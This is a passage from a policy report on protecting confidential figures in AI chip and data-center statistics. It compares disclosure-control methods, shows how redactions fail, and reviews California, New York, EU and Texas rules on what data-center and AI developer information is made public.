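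The agency also has to decide whether to change the multipliers. If it changed them every month, readers could average out much of the error over a year. Keeping them fixed avoids this and preserves growth rates, but if A ever disclosed its true sales for one year, B could estimate A's multiplier and remove it from the other years. SDCTools' *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* covers a related technique, the cell key method, which gives a figure the same noise whenever it combines the same respondents. Readers who find the figure in several tables then can't average the noise away.

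Controlled tabular adjustment makes smaller, deliberate changes, replacing an unsafe figure with a safe one nearby and adjusting others so that the table still adds up. The ministry could publish 1,012,000 AI chips and 538,000 other processors, and leave the total at 1,550,000. B's estimate of A would then be exactly 10 percent too high, and the AI chip figure would be wrong by only 1.2 percent. The ministry would have to tell readers that it had altered the figures, without saying in which direction. Some readers would reasonably prefer a blank to an official number that the ministry knows is false.

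### Why differential privacy fails here

Differential privacy limits how much any one respondent can affect what an agency publishes. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census. A method satisfies it if, for every possible published result,

probability with A's report ≤ e^ε × probability without A's report

and the same holds with the two sides swapped, and for every other respondent. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, including A can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, so a reader can't learn much about A from the result.

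The standard way to protect a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off evenly on both sides. Its standard deviation must be

√2 × (largest change one respondent can make) ÷ ε

Removing A would change the total by 820,000 chips. At ε = 1, the noise therefore needs a standard deviation of about 1,160,000, which is more than the total. The published figure would have a 15 percent chance of being negative. The ministry would need even more noise than this, because basing the noise on a limit of exactly 820,000 would reveal A's sales. It would have to choose a higher limit without looking at A's report.

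A larger ε reduces the noise but makes the privacy guarantee meaningless. Reducing the standard deviation to 50,000, or 5 percent of the total, would require an ε of about 23. A's report could then make some results roughly 10 billion times as likely.

The ministry could promise to hide only changes of up to 10 percent in A's sales, rather than whether A took part at all. The largest change it would have to hide would be 82,000 chips, which would require noise with a standard deviation of about 116,000 chips. But the published total would still have a 30 percent chance of being wrong by more than 100,000 chips, and publishing further totals would require more noise or weaken the protection.

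Unlike the other methods, differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever readers already know. Even if B, C and D pooled their figures, they could not work out A's sales exactly. In a less concentrated market, the noise it adds would also be small relative to the total. If the largest of 400 suppliers sold 10,000 chips, full protection at ε = 1 would need noise with a standard deviation of about 14,000 chips, or 1.4 percent of the total.

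### Asking the dominant supplier for consent

If A waives its protection, the total passes at p = 10, as shown earlier, and the ministry can publish it unchanged. Readers lose far less than under the other solutions, because they get an accurate figure on time.

The waiver becomes riskier for the others if A also lets the ministry publish A's sales. Anyone could then subtract 820,000 from 1,000,000 and learn that B, C and D sold 180,000 between them. The ministry has to test this remainder as a separate total. It passes the p-percent rule at p = 10, because C's estimate of B's sales would be 23 percent too high. But B and C account for 86 percent of the remainder, so it fails a dominance rule with n = 2 and k = 85.

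If D agreed to publish its sales too, the remainder would be 155,000 chips from B and C. Each could then calculate the other's sales exactly, even though A and D had revealed only their own figures. The ministry should therefore test a table again after each waiver, before publishing it.

Waivers should also cover several future years. If A could decide each year after seeing its own results, it might refuse after a bad year, and competitors would learn something from the refusal.

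### Minerals, uranium and Irish data centers

The US Geological Survey, which publishes statistics on markets with very few producers, often withholds figures. In its tungsten table, USGS (2026) prints a W, for withheld, in place of consumption and industry stocks for all five years shown. It also withholds the amount of recycled tungsten, presumably because consumption is roughly recycled metal plus net imports, adjusted for changes in stocks. Readers could calculate consumption if USGS published all the other figures.

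It does give a range for import dependence, more than 50 percent of consumption, and readers can use this to calculate an upper limit on consumption. The 2025 estimates show imports of 11,700 metric tons and exports of 4,700, so net imports were about 7,000. If that was more than half of consumption, consumption must have been below 14,000 tons, ignoring changes in stocks.

For lithium, USGS (2026) reported that US production had increased but withheld the amount. Publishing only the direction of change protects volumes well, but in an industry with very few producers, competitors may still be able to infer how the largest one is doing.

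In its reports on US uranium production, the Energy Information Administration prints a W in place of a figure that would reveal one company's data. In some tables it merges states instead, for example by giving a single figure for Colorado and Texas. Readers can still use the combined figure, although they can't see how it divides between the states.

Ireland publishes more. Its Central Statistics Office (CSO) reports that data centers used 7,663 gigawatt-hours of metered electricity in 2025, up from 1,240 in 2015, and that their share of the national total rose from 5 to 23 percent. The CSO publishes these figures quarterly, even though its *Background Notes* state that a small number of data centers account for most of the consumption.

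Whether that is safe depends on who owns those data centers and how much each uses, which the release doesn't show. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, by Linehan and Dineen, includes the threshold, dominance and p-percent rules, so the office can test the total. The total could pass if three or four operators of similar size used most of the electricity, but if one used 80 percent, the total would be as revealing as the one for the invented market.

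The way Ireland collects the data may help protect confidentiality. The statistics office finds data centers by searching about 2.6 million electricity meters, using names, business parks and high consumption, rather than by asking operators to fill in a form. A competitor can't be sure which meters the total includes, so it can't subtract its own consumption from the total with complete confidence.

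Revisions could weaken this protection, because the office updates earlier years when it finds meters it had missed. The 2024 quarterly figures in CSO's *Data Centres Metered Electricity Consumption 2024* (2025) differ from those in the 2026 release by only 1 or 2 gigawatt-hours, and some of this may be rounding. But if the office added one large data center, the revision would reveal that center's electricity use. Combining several corrections in one revision would be safer.

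### Comparing the methods

For the invented market, with true sales of 1,000,000 chips and 820,000 from A, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the public sees | What B can work out about A | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000,000 | Estimate of 890,000, or 8.5% too high | Fails the p-percent rule at p = 10 |
| Merging with other processors | 1,550,000 | Estimate of 1,440,000, or 76% too high | No separate figure for AI chips |
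| Withholding AI chips and other processors | 1,550,000 and two blanks | The same as with merging | Two lines lost, and every related table needs checking |
| Fixed range | 800,000 to 1,600,000 | At most 1,490,000 | Hides moderate growth |
| Rounding to the nearest 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Best guess still 890,000, but up to 940,000 possible | Protection depends on where the true total falls |
| Index | 100, then 120.5 | A's approximate growth | No market size, and one leaked total reveals every year |
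| One-year delay | 1,000,000, a year late | Estimate of 890,000, a year late | Too late for shortages |
| Multiplicative noise | 1,067,450 in the example | Estimate of 957,450, or 17% too high | Total wrong by almost 7% |
| Controlled adjustment | 1,012,000 | Estimate of 902,000, or 10% too high | Official figure is knowingly false |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1, hiding all of A's sales | Total with a typical error of 1,160,000 | Almost nothing | Total is useless |
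| Differential privacy, ε = 1, hiding 10% of A's sales | Total with a typical error of 116,000 | A rough estimate | Often wrong by more than 10% |
| Waiver from A | 1,000,000 | Estimate of 890,000, with A's permission | Depends on A, and can expose B, C and D if A's own sales appear too |

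## Redacting reports for publication

License decisions, survey reports and companies' comments on proposed rules mix confidential figures with reasoning that the public should be able to read. Agencies usually keep a complete version of each document for officials and a redacted one for everyone else. The company that supplied the information normally prepares both, because it knows which numbers are secret. But it has an incentive to redact too much, so an official has to check its redactions.

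### Preparing the two versions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal on AI reporting explained how to redact public comments on the rule, but not the compute reports themselves. According to the Federal Register, a company whose comment contained confidential information had to file a confidential version with a file name starting with "BC" and mark each page containing that information "BUSINESS CONFIDENTIAL" at the top. It also had to file a public version with a file name starting with "P" and the label "PUBLIC". The company had to justify the confidentiality in writing and cite the law it was relying on.

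The Bureau would assume that a file with neither prefix was public and post it online. This default is dangerous because an employee who forgot a two-letter prefix could publish the company's secrets. For compute reports, it would be safer to treat an unlabeled file as confidential and ask the company about it.

The US International Trade Commission, which investigates whether imports harm American industries, requires more from companies. Under its rule, as the U.S. Court of International Trade reproduces it, a company must describe the information, justify keeping it secret and certify under oath that nothing substantially identical is public. The company must also bracket each confidential passage and supply a public copy. In some investigations, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) gives the company one more business day to file the public copy, after which the brackets are final.

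In its own public reports, the Commission prints three asterisks in place of each confidential figure. If it investigated C, from the invented market, its confidential report might contain this sentence:

> C sold [45,000] chips last year at an average of [22,000] dollars each.

The public would see:

> C sold *** chips last year at an average of *** dollars each.

Readers learn little from asterisks, so some agencies also require a non-confidential summary. The US government requires one in disputes over unfair foreign trade practices, under a rule that CustomsMobile reproduces. C's summary might say that its sales rose 10 to 20 percent and that most of its customers were cloud companies.

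Under the Trade Commission's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a written description of confidential numbers, such as a discussion of trends, is treated as public unless the company shows good cause to keep it confidential. This default is sensible for most industries, but with only four suppliers, even "the largest supplier's sales fell sharply" would identify supplier A, which would probably have good cause to object.

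An agency needs a way to settle disagreements with companies over what is confidential. The Trade Commission's Secretary rules on whether information qualifies as confidential, and the company can appeal to the commissioners, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). The current rule on eCFR, the government's online edition, also lets a company request a ruling before it hands over the information. That option would suit a voluntary survey of chip prices, but suppliers could use it to delay their answers to a compulsory one.

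### How redaction fails

A black box drawn over a number in a PDF may leave the number in the file, where a reader can recover it by copying the box and pasting the text into another document. Reporters recovered redacted text this way in 2019 from a court filing by lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman.

The Bureau's 2024 instructions encouraged companies to avoid such errors by printing the public version and scanning it. A scan is a picture of the page, so it has no hidden text.

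A scan can reveal redacted text that a person reading the paper copy would miss. In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission was in court trying to stop Microsoft from buying the game publisher Activision, and one of the documents came from Jim Ryan, the head of Sony's PlayStation business. Someone seemed to have redacted it with a black marker, but readers of the scanned copy could make out some of the figures underneath (Schneier, 2023, *Redacting Documents with a Black Sharpie Doesn't Work*). The document covered Sony's profit-sharing with publishers and its revenue from Activision's *Call of Duty*.

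PC Gamer's *Sony's advanced black marker technology fails to stop super sleuths* gives two of the figures, development costs of $212 million for one game and $220 million for another. Reporters and Sony's competitors downloaded the document before the court removed it, according to Slashdot's *Sony's Confidential PlayStation Secrets Just Spilled Because of a Sharpie*.

Marker ink can become lighter in a scan, as Marathe explains in *Sony's Sharpie Redaction Gaffe Is Egregious, But Underscores Common E-Discovery Gaps*, but it isn't certain that this happened to the Sony documents. In a comment on Schneier's post, Daniel Siegel, a coauthor of a guide to Adobe Acrobat, argued that the rounded ends of the black bars came from Acrobat's highlighter, which someone had left slightly transparent. Another comment quotes The Verge's correction that nobody knows who made the redactions. Sony wasn't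 a party to the case and had repeatedly asked for the material to be sealed or redacted.

The Bureau's advice would not have prevented either mistake, because a scanner copies whatever is faintly visible on the page. It is safer to replace the figures with asterisks in a copy of the original text before printing and scanning it. A colleague who didn't make the redactions should then try to undo them by copying the text and raising the contrast.

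The length of a gap can also reveal the text removed from it. Suppose a decision hides a buyer's name, and readers know that the buyer is Amazon, Google or Oracle. All three names have six letters, but in 12-point Times New Roman "Oracle" is about 11 millimeters wide, "Google" 12.5 and "Amazon" 14, so a reader could identify the buyer by measuring the gap. The Trade Commission's asterisks avoid this because they take up the same space whatever they replace.

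Long documents often repeat a figure, and an editor may remove it in one place but not in another. The editor might delete C's figure of 45,000 chips from a table but leave "an increase of 5,000 from last year's 40,000" in the summary. Searching for "45,000" would not find that phrase, or a bar chart that readers can measure against its axis.

Percentages can restore a number even if the editor has removed it everywhere. Suppose a decision on C's export license contains this sentence:

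> C sold *** chips last year, of which 9,000, or 20 percent, went to its largest customer.

A reader can divide to get C's sales:

9,000 ÷ 0.20 = 45,000

If the ministry had rounded the percentage to a whole number, the true share could have been anywhere from 19.5 to 20.5 percent, and C's sales anywhere from about 43,900 to 46,150. The reader's estimate would still have been off by less than 3 percent. Rounding protects C much better when the share is small. If 450 chips were reported as 1 percent of C's sales, total sales could be anywhere from 30,000 to 90,000.

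The ministry can fix the sentence by removing either the 9,000 or the 20 percent. But if the customer has already announced that it bought 9,000 chips, the ministry has to remove the percentage.

### Publishing findings from a confidential chip survey

An agency can avoid many of these problems by writing a new report instead of redacting companies' answers. The Bureau did this in December 2024 with a survey on mature-node chips, which come from older manufacturing processes and go into products such as cars and medical devices. It wanted to know how much American companies relied on foundries owned by Chinese companies. It received answers from 97 companies that use these chips and surveyed 22 organizations that supply them.

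The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors* gives most of its results as shares. Chinese foundries had made about 2.8 percent of the chips in users' products by number and 1.3 percent by value, while 44 percent of users couldn't tell whether their products contained any of these chips. Where suppliers' prices could be compared, the median price at Chinese foundries was 10 percent lower than elsewhere, but the report leaves out the prices themselves.

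The report also leaves out the respondents' names and individual figures, and replaces names in quotations with "[company]". It does name two Chinese manufacturers, SMIC and Hua Hong, which weren't respondents. Together they made 78 percent of the chips that US companies ordered from Chinese foundries, but the report doesn't give each one's share.

Readers can convert some of the percentages back into counts. The report says 77 percent of the suppliers expected to use foundries more worldwide and 32 percent expected to use Chinese foundries more. Since there were 22 suppliers, those percentages must represent 17 and 7 suppliers. This seems harmless, because the report doesn't identify them.

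Another figure is more revealing. Three large companies accounted for 80 percent of the users' estimated consumption of chips from Chinese foundries. The report puts the value of all the users' chips at $111 billion, so if the 80 percent refers to value, the three companies used about

$111 billion × 0.013 × 0.8 ≈ $1.15 billion

of these chips. A company that recognized itself as one of the three could subtract its own share to find what the other two used together. It couldn't separate them, though, and might not know who they were. The Bureau also had a good reason to include the figure, since readers should know that an estimate for 97 companies depends mostly on three.

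This approach would protect AI chip suppliers less well, especially if the report quoted them. One supplier in the survey said it knew of no cost-effective US foundry with enough capacity for two particular kinds of chip. A competitor might be able to guess which of 22 organizations said this, and almost certainly could if there were only four suppliers. An agency writing about AI chips should probably paraphrase suppliers' comments and leave out technical details that only one supplier would mention.

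### Redaction under California and New York law

Two state laws let AI developers redact their own safety documents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a transparency report for each new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

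*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) allows a developer to make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Martinez (2025) points out that the right to redact covers only published documents. So a developer may have to send the state information covered by a confidentiality agreement with a partner, even if it could redact that information from a published document. Incident reports and risk assessments sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so a competitor couldn't request them, but the partner might still object to the disclosure. Developers can avoid this problem in new contracts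 by allowing disclosures that the law requires.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text from the New York State Senate has the same grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period as SB 53. The stricter version that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required developers to keep the full safety protocol for as long as the model was in use and for five years after that, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). It would also have required them to make unredacted versions available to the attorney general and state security officials, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The amendment, signed in March 2026, dropped that requirement.

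California will publish anonymized annual reports on serious safety incidents from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. The reports can't include trade secrets, but anonymity will be weak because there are so few developers. If California's report described a single theft of model weights, every other developer would know the weights weren't theirs, and press coverage might identify the victim.

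Neither law requires developers to report or publish their training compute. The 10²⁶ threshold only determines which models the laws cover. But New York will publish a list of registered large developers, and a company on that list has presumably trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold.

New York could plausibly require developers to report training compute without passing a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the state office in charge consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. Developers should already have the number, because National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises them to record the computing assumptions they used to decide whether the law covers them.

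### Detecting over-redaction

Companies and officials both have reasons to redact too much. Officials can get into serious trouble for releasing a secret but rarely for withholding a harmless fact. In *In re US*, the federal appeals judge Dyk (2026) describes how the Trade Commission treated every answer to its questionnaires in import cases as confidential, even when the company hadn't asked for secrecy and the law didn't require it.

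It was convenient for companies, which didn't have to mark anything or, in many cases, pay a lawyer to do it. In *Answering Dumping Questionnaires Just Got Harder*, the trade lawyer Forgue (2026) concludes from the ruling that companies can no longer rely on it. Marking each secret is more work, but it gives an official specific claims to check, and the extra work should be small for a form with ten questions about chip sales.

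A reviewer can start by checking whether the redacted facts are already public. If Nvidia redacted the figure of 4 million Hopper chips that its chief executive had already announced, the reviewer should restore it. The reviewer can also compare what different companies redact. If three companies leave their delivery dates visible and a fourth hides its own, the fourth should have to explain why.

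The reviewer should also ask for a separate reason for each redaction instead of one for the whole document. The reason should be specific enough for an official to assess, such as "a competitor could use this price to underbid us next quarter," which also suggests when the redaction should end. "Confidential business information" is too vague to assess. A failed safety test may embarrass a developer without helping its competitors, in which case it is probably not a trade secret.

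These checks work best when the reviewer can read the full text. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first failure to publish a compliant document, and a document with unnecessary redactions arguably doesn't comply. But since the amendment, the state has no automatic right to see what a developer removed. The Act mentions sending safety frameworks to the state's AI office as one possible new requirement, so the office could try to restore that access by rule. Illinois will require independent audits of developers' safety compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If those auditors can read the unredacted documents, they could check a sample of the redactions without giving the state another copy of the secrets.

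## Deciding how much the public should see

An official who reviews redactions has to know which facts should be public. Governments can keep every company's figures secret, rule on each claim of secrecy, set a date for release, give approved researchers access, or publish them with company names. The European Union and Texas have recently tried several of these policies on data centers, and the results give some idea of how AI chip suppliers might respond.

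### Five policies

Keeping every company's answers confidential is the cheapest policy to run and the easiest for companies to trust. Under the plan for Form EIA-872, for example, an American data center's owner would know before answering that the government will publish only aggregates. But this policy also withholds figures that would hurt nobody if released, and officials never have to consider whether the public needs them.

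If companies must justify each confidentiality claim, an official can keep C's prices in the invented market secret and still release its delivery dates. Handling each claim separately takes a lot of work, though. The EU collects 24 performance indicators from each data center, so the 770 that reported in the first round could have made almost 18,500 claims. Officials can save effort by ruling only when somebody requests a figure, but then companies don't know in advance what will stay secret.

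An expiry date suits secrets that lose their value, such as the price of a chip that nobody buys anymore. It is much less suitable for a data center's power capacity, which may hardly change in ten years. A scheduled release can also weaken the protection of newer figures, for example if a ministry has used the same noise multipliers every year.

Approved researchers can study company-level figures without making them public. However, a resident who wants to object to a data center's permit can't wait for a research project, and the agency that holds the data decides which questions are worth answering.

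Publishing figures under each company's name lets outsiders check the figures and hold the company responsible for them. It also helps small buyers, who can't pay for the market research that large buyers use. The biggest objection is that a government can't take the figures back if it misjudges the harm of publishing them.

### The EU's secrecy clause

A 2023 EU directive on energy efficiency came close to requiring data centers to report publicly by name. It requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to publish each site's owner, location, power, energy use and water use, except for trade secrets. It also created a European database, from which the public can see only aggregated data.

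The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set the rules for that database. Under Article 5, the Commission and member states must "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres." The article classifies all of it as commercially sensitive, and the public gets only national and EU figures. In the preamble, the Commission cites the directive's exception for trade secrets and its requirement that public access be aggregated. The confidentiality rule seems too broad, because the directive's limit on what the database displays doesn't by itself require officials to refuse every request for one site's water use.

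Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, traced the clause to industry lobbying. The Commission's December 2023 draft provided for publication in aggregated form. Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, then both proposed the same new article, which would classify all information on individual data centers as confidential on commercial grounds. The article was also meant to block freedom-of-information requests. The Commission added it to the final text almost word for word, but told the reporters that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal.

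Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by barristers, points out that the Commission received more than a hundred submissions and did not adopt some of the changes Microsoft and DigitalEurope requested. Using a company's wording isn't necessarily wrong if its reasons are good.

Microsoft gave two main reasons. It argued that competitors could tell from each site's electricity use and data traffic where demand was high and where to invest. It also warned that attackers who knew a site's bandwidth could work out how much traffic would overwhelm it. The security argument is strong for bandwidth, but it doesn't justify keeping a site's yearly water use secret. The commercial argument is plausible for electricity, although competitors can already see where large data centers are being built.

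Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules, in particular the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public access to environmental information. The convention lets authorities withhold commercial information to protect a legitimate economic interest, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure.

According to Landmark Chambers, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that officials must weigh these interests in each case. Lawmakers can give them general criteria but can't do the weighing in advance. The committee that oversees the convention has also found Slovakia in breach for declaring whole categories of nuclear information unconditionally confidential.

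The scholars appear to have the better argument. The Commission could reply that its clause only establishes a commercial interest, which officials can still weigh against the public interest when someone requests a figure. But the instruction to keep everything confidential leaves them little room to do so, and in early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they were obliged to keep all information on individual data centers confidential.

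The convention protects access to information on emissions even more strongly. This helps people asking about a data center's back-up generators more than people asking about its total electricity use, because most emissions from grid power come from power stations elsewhere. Operators report the generators' output separately, so officials could release it without the rest.

### Whether secrecy secured cooperation

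Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Even with the figures kept secret, only 36 percent of eligible data centers, around 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data accurate and reliable.

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) gives slightly different figures for the first round. It counts 770 reports from an estimated 2,199 data centers of all sizes, or 35 percent, and identifies 608 of the 770 as above the 500-kilowatt threshold. Nobody knows how many of the 2,199 had to report. If all of them did, about 28 percent complied, but the rate would be higher if many were below the threshold. The consultants who analyzed the reports judged the data from 76.8 percent of the participating data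 centers reliable. Some of the rest had reported figures implying that they ran at full load for more than the 8,760 hours in a year.

The promise of secrecy was therefore not enough to make most operators report. Even fewer might have reported without it, but nobody ran the same survey without that promise. The same secrecy clause applied everywhere, so it can't explain the large differences between countries. Among countries with usable reports, the share of data centers that reported ranged from 4 percent in Latvia to 73 percent in Germany, with 13 percent in Italy and 50 percent in France. Germany's share is partly due to a national law that also covers smaller sites. Six countries supplied no figures that the consultants could use.

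The consultants blame late national systems, technical problems with uploading data, and limits on what colocation operators, which rent out space for customers' own servers, can report. These operators often can't see data about the servers or have promised not to disclose it. Keeping the database secret helps only with the promises, because an operator still can't report figures it doesn't have. Secrecy may also have made the data worse, since people outside government couldn't point out impossible figures.

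### Countries with only one data center

The Commission's rules also failed to protect some of the figures they were meant to keep secret. An annex to the 2024 regulation requires publication of each country's total computing power, energy use and water use. Averages by type or size of data center must cover at least three data centers, but the annex sets no such minimum for these totals. The Commission also has a public dashboard for the aggregates listed in the annex, and the annex gives the totals no extra protection there.

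Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had only one reporting data center in the first round. The national totals in the 2025 report are therefore that data center's own figures:

| Country | Installed computing power | Energy used in a year | Water used in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 0.88 megawatts | 7.71 gigawatt-hours | 280 cubic meters |
| Hungary | 0.53 megawatts | 6.52 gigawatt-hours | 0 |
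| Latvia | 0.70 megawatts | 6.30 gigawatt-hours | 60 cubic meters |
| Malta | 0.64 megawatts | 7.95 gigawatt-hours | 0 |

Readers can also work out how close to full power the data center's computing equipment ran. The report gives Croatia's power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, as 1.38. The equipment therefore used 7.71 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 5.6 gigawatt-hours. Running at full power all year, it would have used 0.88 megawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.7 gigawatt-hours, so it ran at about 72 percent of its installed power on average. A competitor would still have to find out which of Croatia's estimated 19 data centers this was.

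Luxembourg had two reporting data centers, one between 1 and 2 megawatts and the other above 10. Their combined power was 11.2 megawatts, so the smaller one must have had between 1 and 1.2 megawatts and the larger one between 10 and 10.2. Either operator could find the other's exact figure by subtraction. The consultants also withheld the average PUE of two Finnish data centers in one table but gave it as 2.56 elsewhere in the report.

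The commercial harm is probably small, because most of these sites are small. But it is hard to defend rules that reveal the water use of a half-megawatt site in Hungary but hide that of a 100-megawatt site from its neighbors. The Commission should at least apply the minimum of three to national totals.

### What the EU has changed

In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the secrecy clause. They accused the Commission of failing to balance commercial confidentiality against the public interest, as Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*. The members were especially worried because the Commission wants to triple the EU's data-center capacity within five years.

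The European Commission was already revising its rules. Its March draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), kept the clause but made an exception for a new public label for each data center. A revised draft followed in July, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), and the Commission published the final version on September 21. Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) describes the addition of nuclear energy as the main change from the draft.

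The regulation kept the secrecy clause. Information about a facility stays confidential unless it appears on the label, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to object to the regulation but could not amend it. If it passed this scrutiny, the first labels are due by August 15, 2027.

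Each label will grade a data center from A to G on PUE and on water use per unit of computing energy. It will also cover energy sources and services to the grid, but not the site's total electricity use. The grades make it easy to compare two sites' efficiency, but they can mislead people who care about the local water supply. A data center whose equipment draws 100 megawatts all year and uses 0.1 liters of water per kilowatt-hour would get an A for water while using 87,600 cubic meters. One that draws 1 megawatt all year and uses 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour would get a G but use only about 10,500 cubic meters.

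The new rules also end the collection of data on bandwidth and traffic, which removes Microsoft's best security argument. That change would have been a good opportunity to reconsider whether the remaining figures needed to be secret.

### The Texas audit

Texas promised secrecy too, but it gave data centers a strong reason to answer. In August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state regulators and ERCOT, which runs the state's main power grid, to audit data-center projects. ERCOT surveyed 461 projects, each requesting at least 25 megawatts, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

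Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) describes the audit's more than 250 questions, which range from water sources to finances and ownership. ERCOT promised to keep individual answers confidential and publish them only in aggregate, if at all. It would tell the governor's office and the state's utility commission which projects didn't answer. The governor had paused grid approvals for large new data centers until the audit was over.

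By December 3, 95 percent of the projects had responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. Earlier surveys in Texas had much lower response rates. Marfa Public Radio's *Texas asked data centers to report their water use* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of the state's 341 data centers answered a utility commission survey earlier in the year. Only 17 percent answered the state water board's 2025 survey, even though failing to answer is a misdemeanor.

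The pause probably raised the response rate more than the promise of secrecy did. A developer waiting for a grid connection can lose a lot of money from a delay, while the operator of a data center that is already running has less to fear from a survey. Secrecy may have made the answers more candid, but the response rate doesn't show whether it did.

ERCOT later asked the developers for permission to publish their individual energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. Only six of the more than 400 projects had agreed by the morning of December 3. ERCOT thought concerns about exact locations were partly responsible, so it decided to ask for the county instead. It plans to finish the audit by December 10, present the results on December 17, and in January publish the answers of those who agree.

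The six acceptances are weak evidence of how developers feel about publishing any particular figure. ERCOT wouldn't let them choose which items to release, so a company willing to publish its water use but not its noise levels had to refuse everything. Refusing was also easy, because regulators won't publish a list of the companies that refused. Developers also had a political reason to be cautious, since the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had promised a moratorium on data centers.

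Voluntary publication could expose projects that refuse permission, just as the waivers could in the invented market. ERCOT should therefore finish collecting permissions before it decides which county totals are safe to publish.

### Electricity use and chip prices

The public has a better claim to know how much electricity and water a data center uses than what it paid for its chips. People who live nearby share its grid and water supply, whether or not they do business with it. They also need figures for that site, because they can't judge from a national total whether their own reservoir is at risk. In the EU, the Aarhus Convention gives them a right to request environmental information, but the United States isn't a party to it, so Texans can't rely on it.

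Chip prices mostly affect the companies that buy and sell the chips. If a supplier charges one customer $32,000 per chip and another $28,000, the first customer would like to know, but people who live near its data center have little need to. The public has an interest in whether the market is competitive and whether subsidies are the right size. Officials can study individual prices in confidence to answer those questions, and averages are often enough for everyone else. Publishing each supplier's current prices could hurt the public by making it easier for suppliers to avoid competing. The public has a much stronger claim to see prices when taxpayers pay for the chips, because then taxpayers are the customers.

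The two kinds of information can't be separated completely, because outsiders can use a site's power demand to estimate how many chips it holds. An operator can reasonably object to disclosing that demand, especially if the figure reveals a planned expansion. But the estimate is rough, and it doesn't reveal what the operator paid for the chips. Last year's electricity use is also less sensitive than next year's planned capacity. Proposed data centers are the hard case, because residents need to know the planned capacity before officials approve the project.

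### Questions to ask about each figure

An agency doesn't have to choose one policy for an entire form. For each data field, an official could ask:

1. Does the figure measure a cost or risk to people outside the company and its customers?
2. Do those people need the figure for one site or company, or would a total, range or ratio be enough?
3. How would a competitor, customer or attacker use the figure, and how much would it add to what they already know?
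4. When would that harm end?
5. What else could readers calculate by combining the figure with others?

The company should answer the third question, since it knows its competitors, but an official should check the answer. If outsiders need the exact figure and the company can't describe a specific harm, the agency should publish it under the company's name. If both sides have a good case, the agency should look for a less revealing version that still gives the public what it needs. The agency can reasonably keep a figure secret by default when it affects nobody outside the company.

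These would be reasonable starting points, with exceptions for military sites:

| Data field | Public's claim | Main risk | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site's yearly water use | Strong, because neighbors share the supply | Usually small | Publish by name |
| A site's yearly electricity use | Strong, because neighbors share the grid | Reveals a rough chip count | Publish by name after the year ends |
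| A site's bandwidth | Weak | Helps attackers | Don't collect it without a specific need |
| Price each customer paid for chips | Weak, unless taxpayers paid | Weaker competition and bargaining power | Keep secret, with access for approved researchers |
| A supplier's yearly chip sales | Moderate, for industrial planning | Reveals market share and helps rivals estimate prices | Publish only a protected total, and review the secrecy after a few years |
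| Compute used to train a model | Moderate, for judging safety rules | Reveals a developer's methods and rough cluster size | Publish a broad range |
| Names of chip buyers | Moderate, where smuggling is a concern | Reveals customer lists and can alert suspects | Share with enforcement officials |

An agency should decide what it will publish before it collects the data, and state this next to each question on the form. Once it has promised to keep everything secret, it needs each company's permission to publish anything, and ERCOT's experience suggests that few companies will agree. ERCOT could have announced at the start that it would publish each project's water use but keep the project's finances confidential. With grid approvals on hold, most developers would probably have answered anyway.
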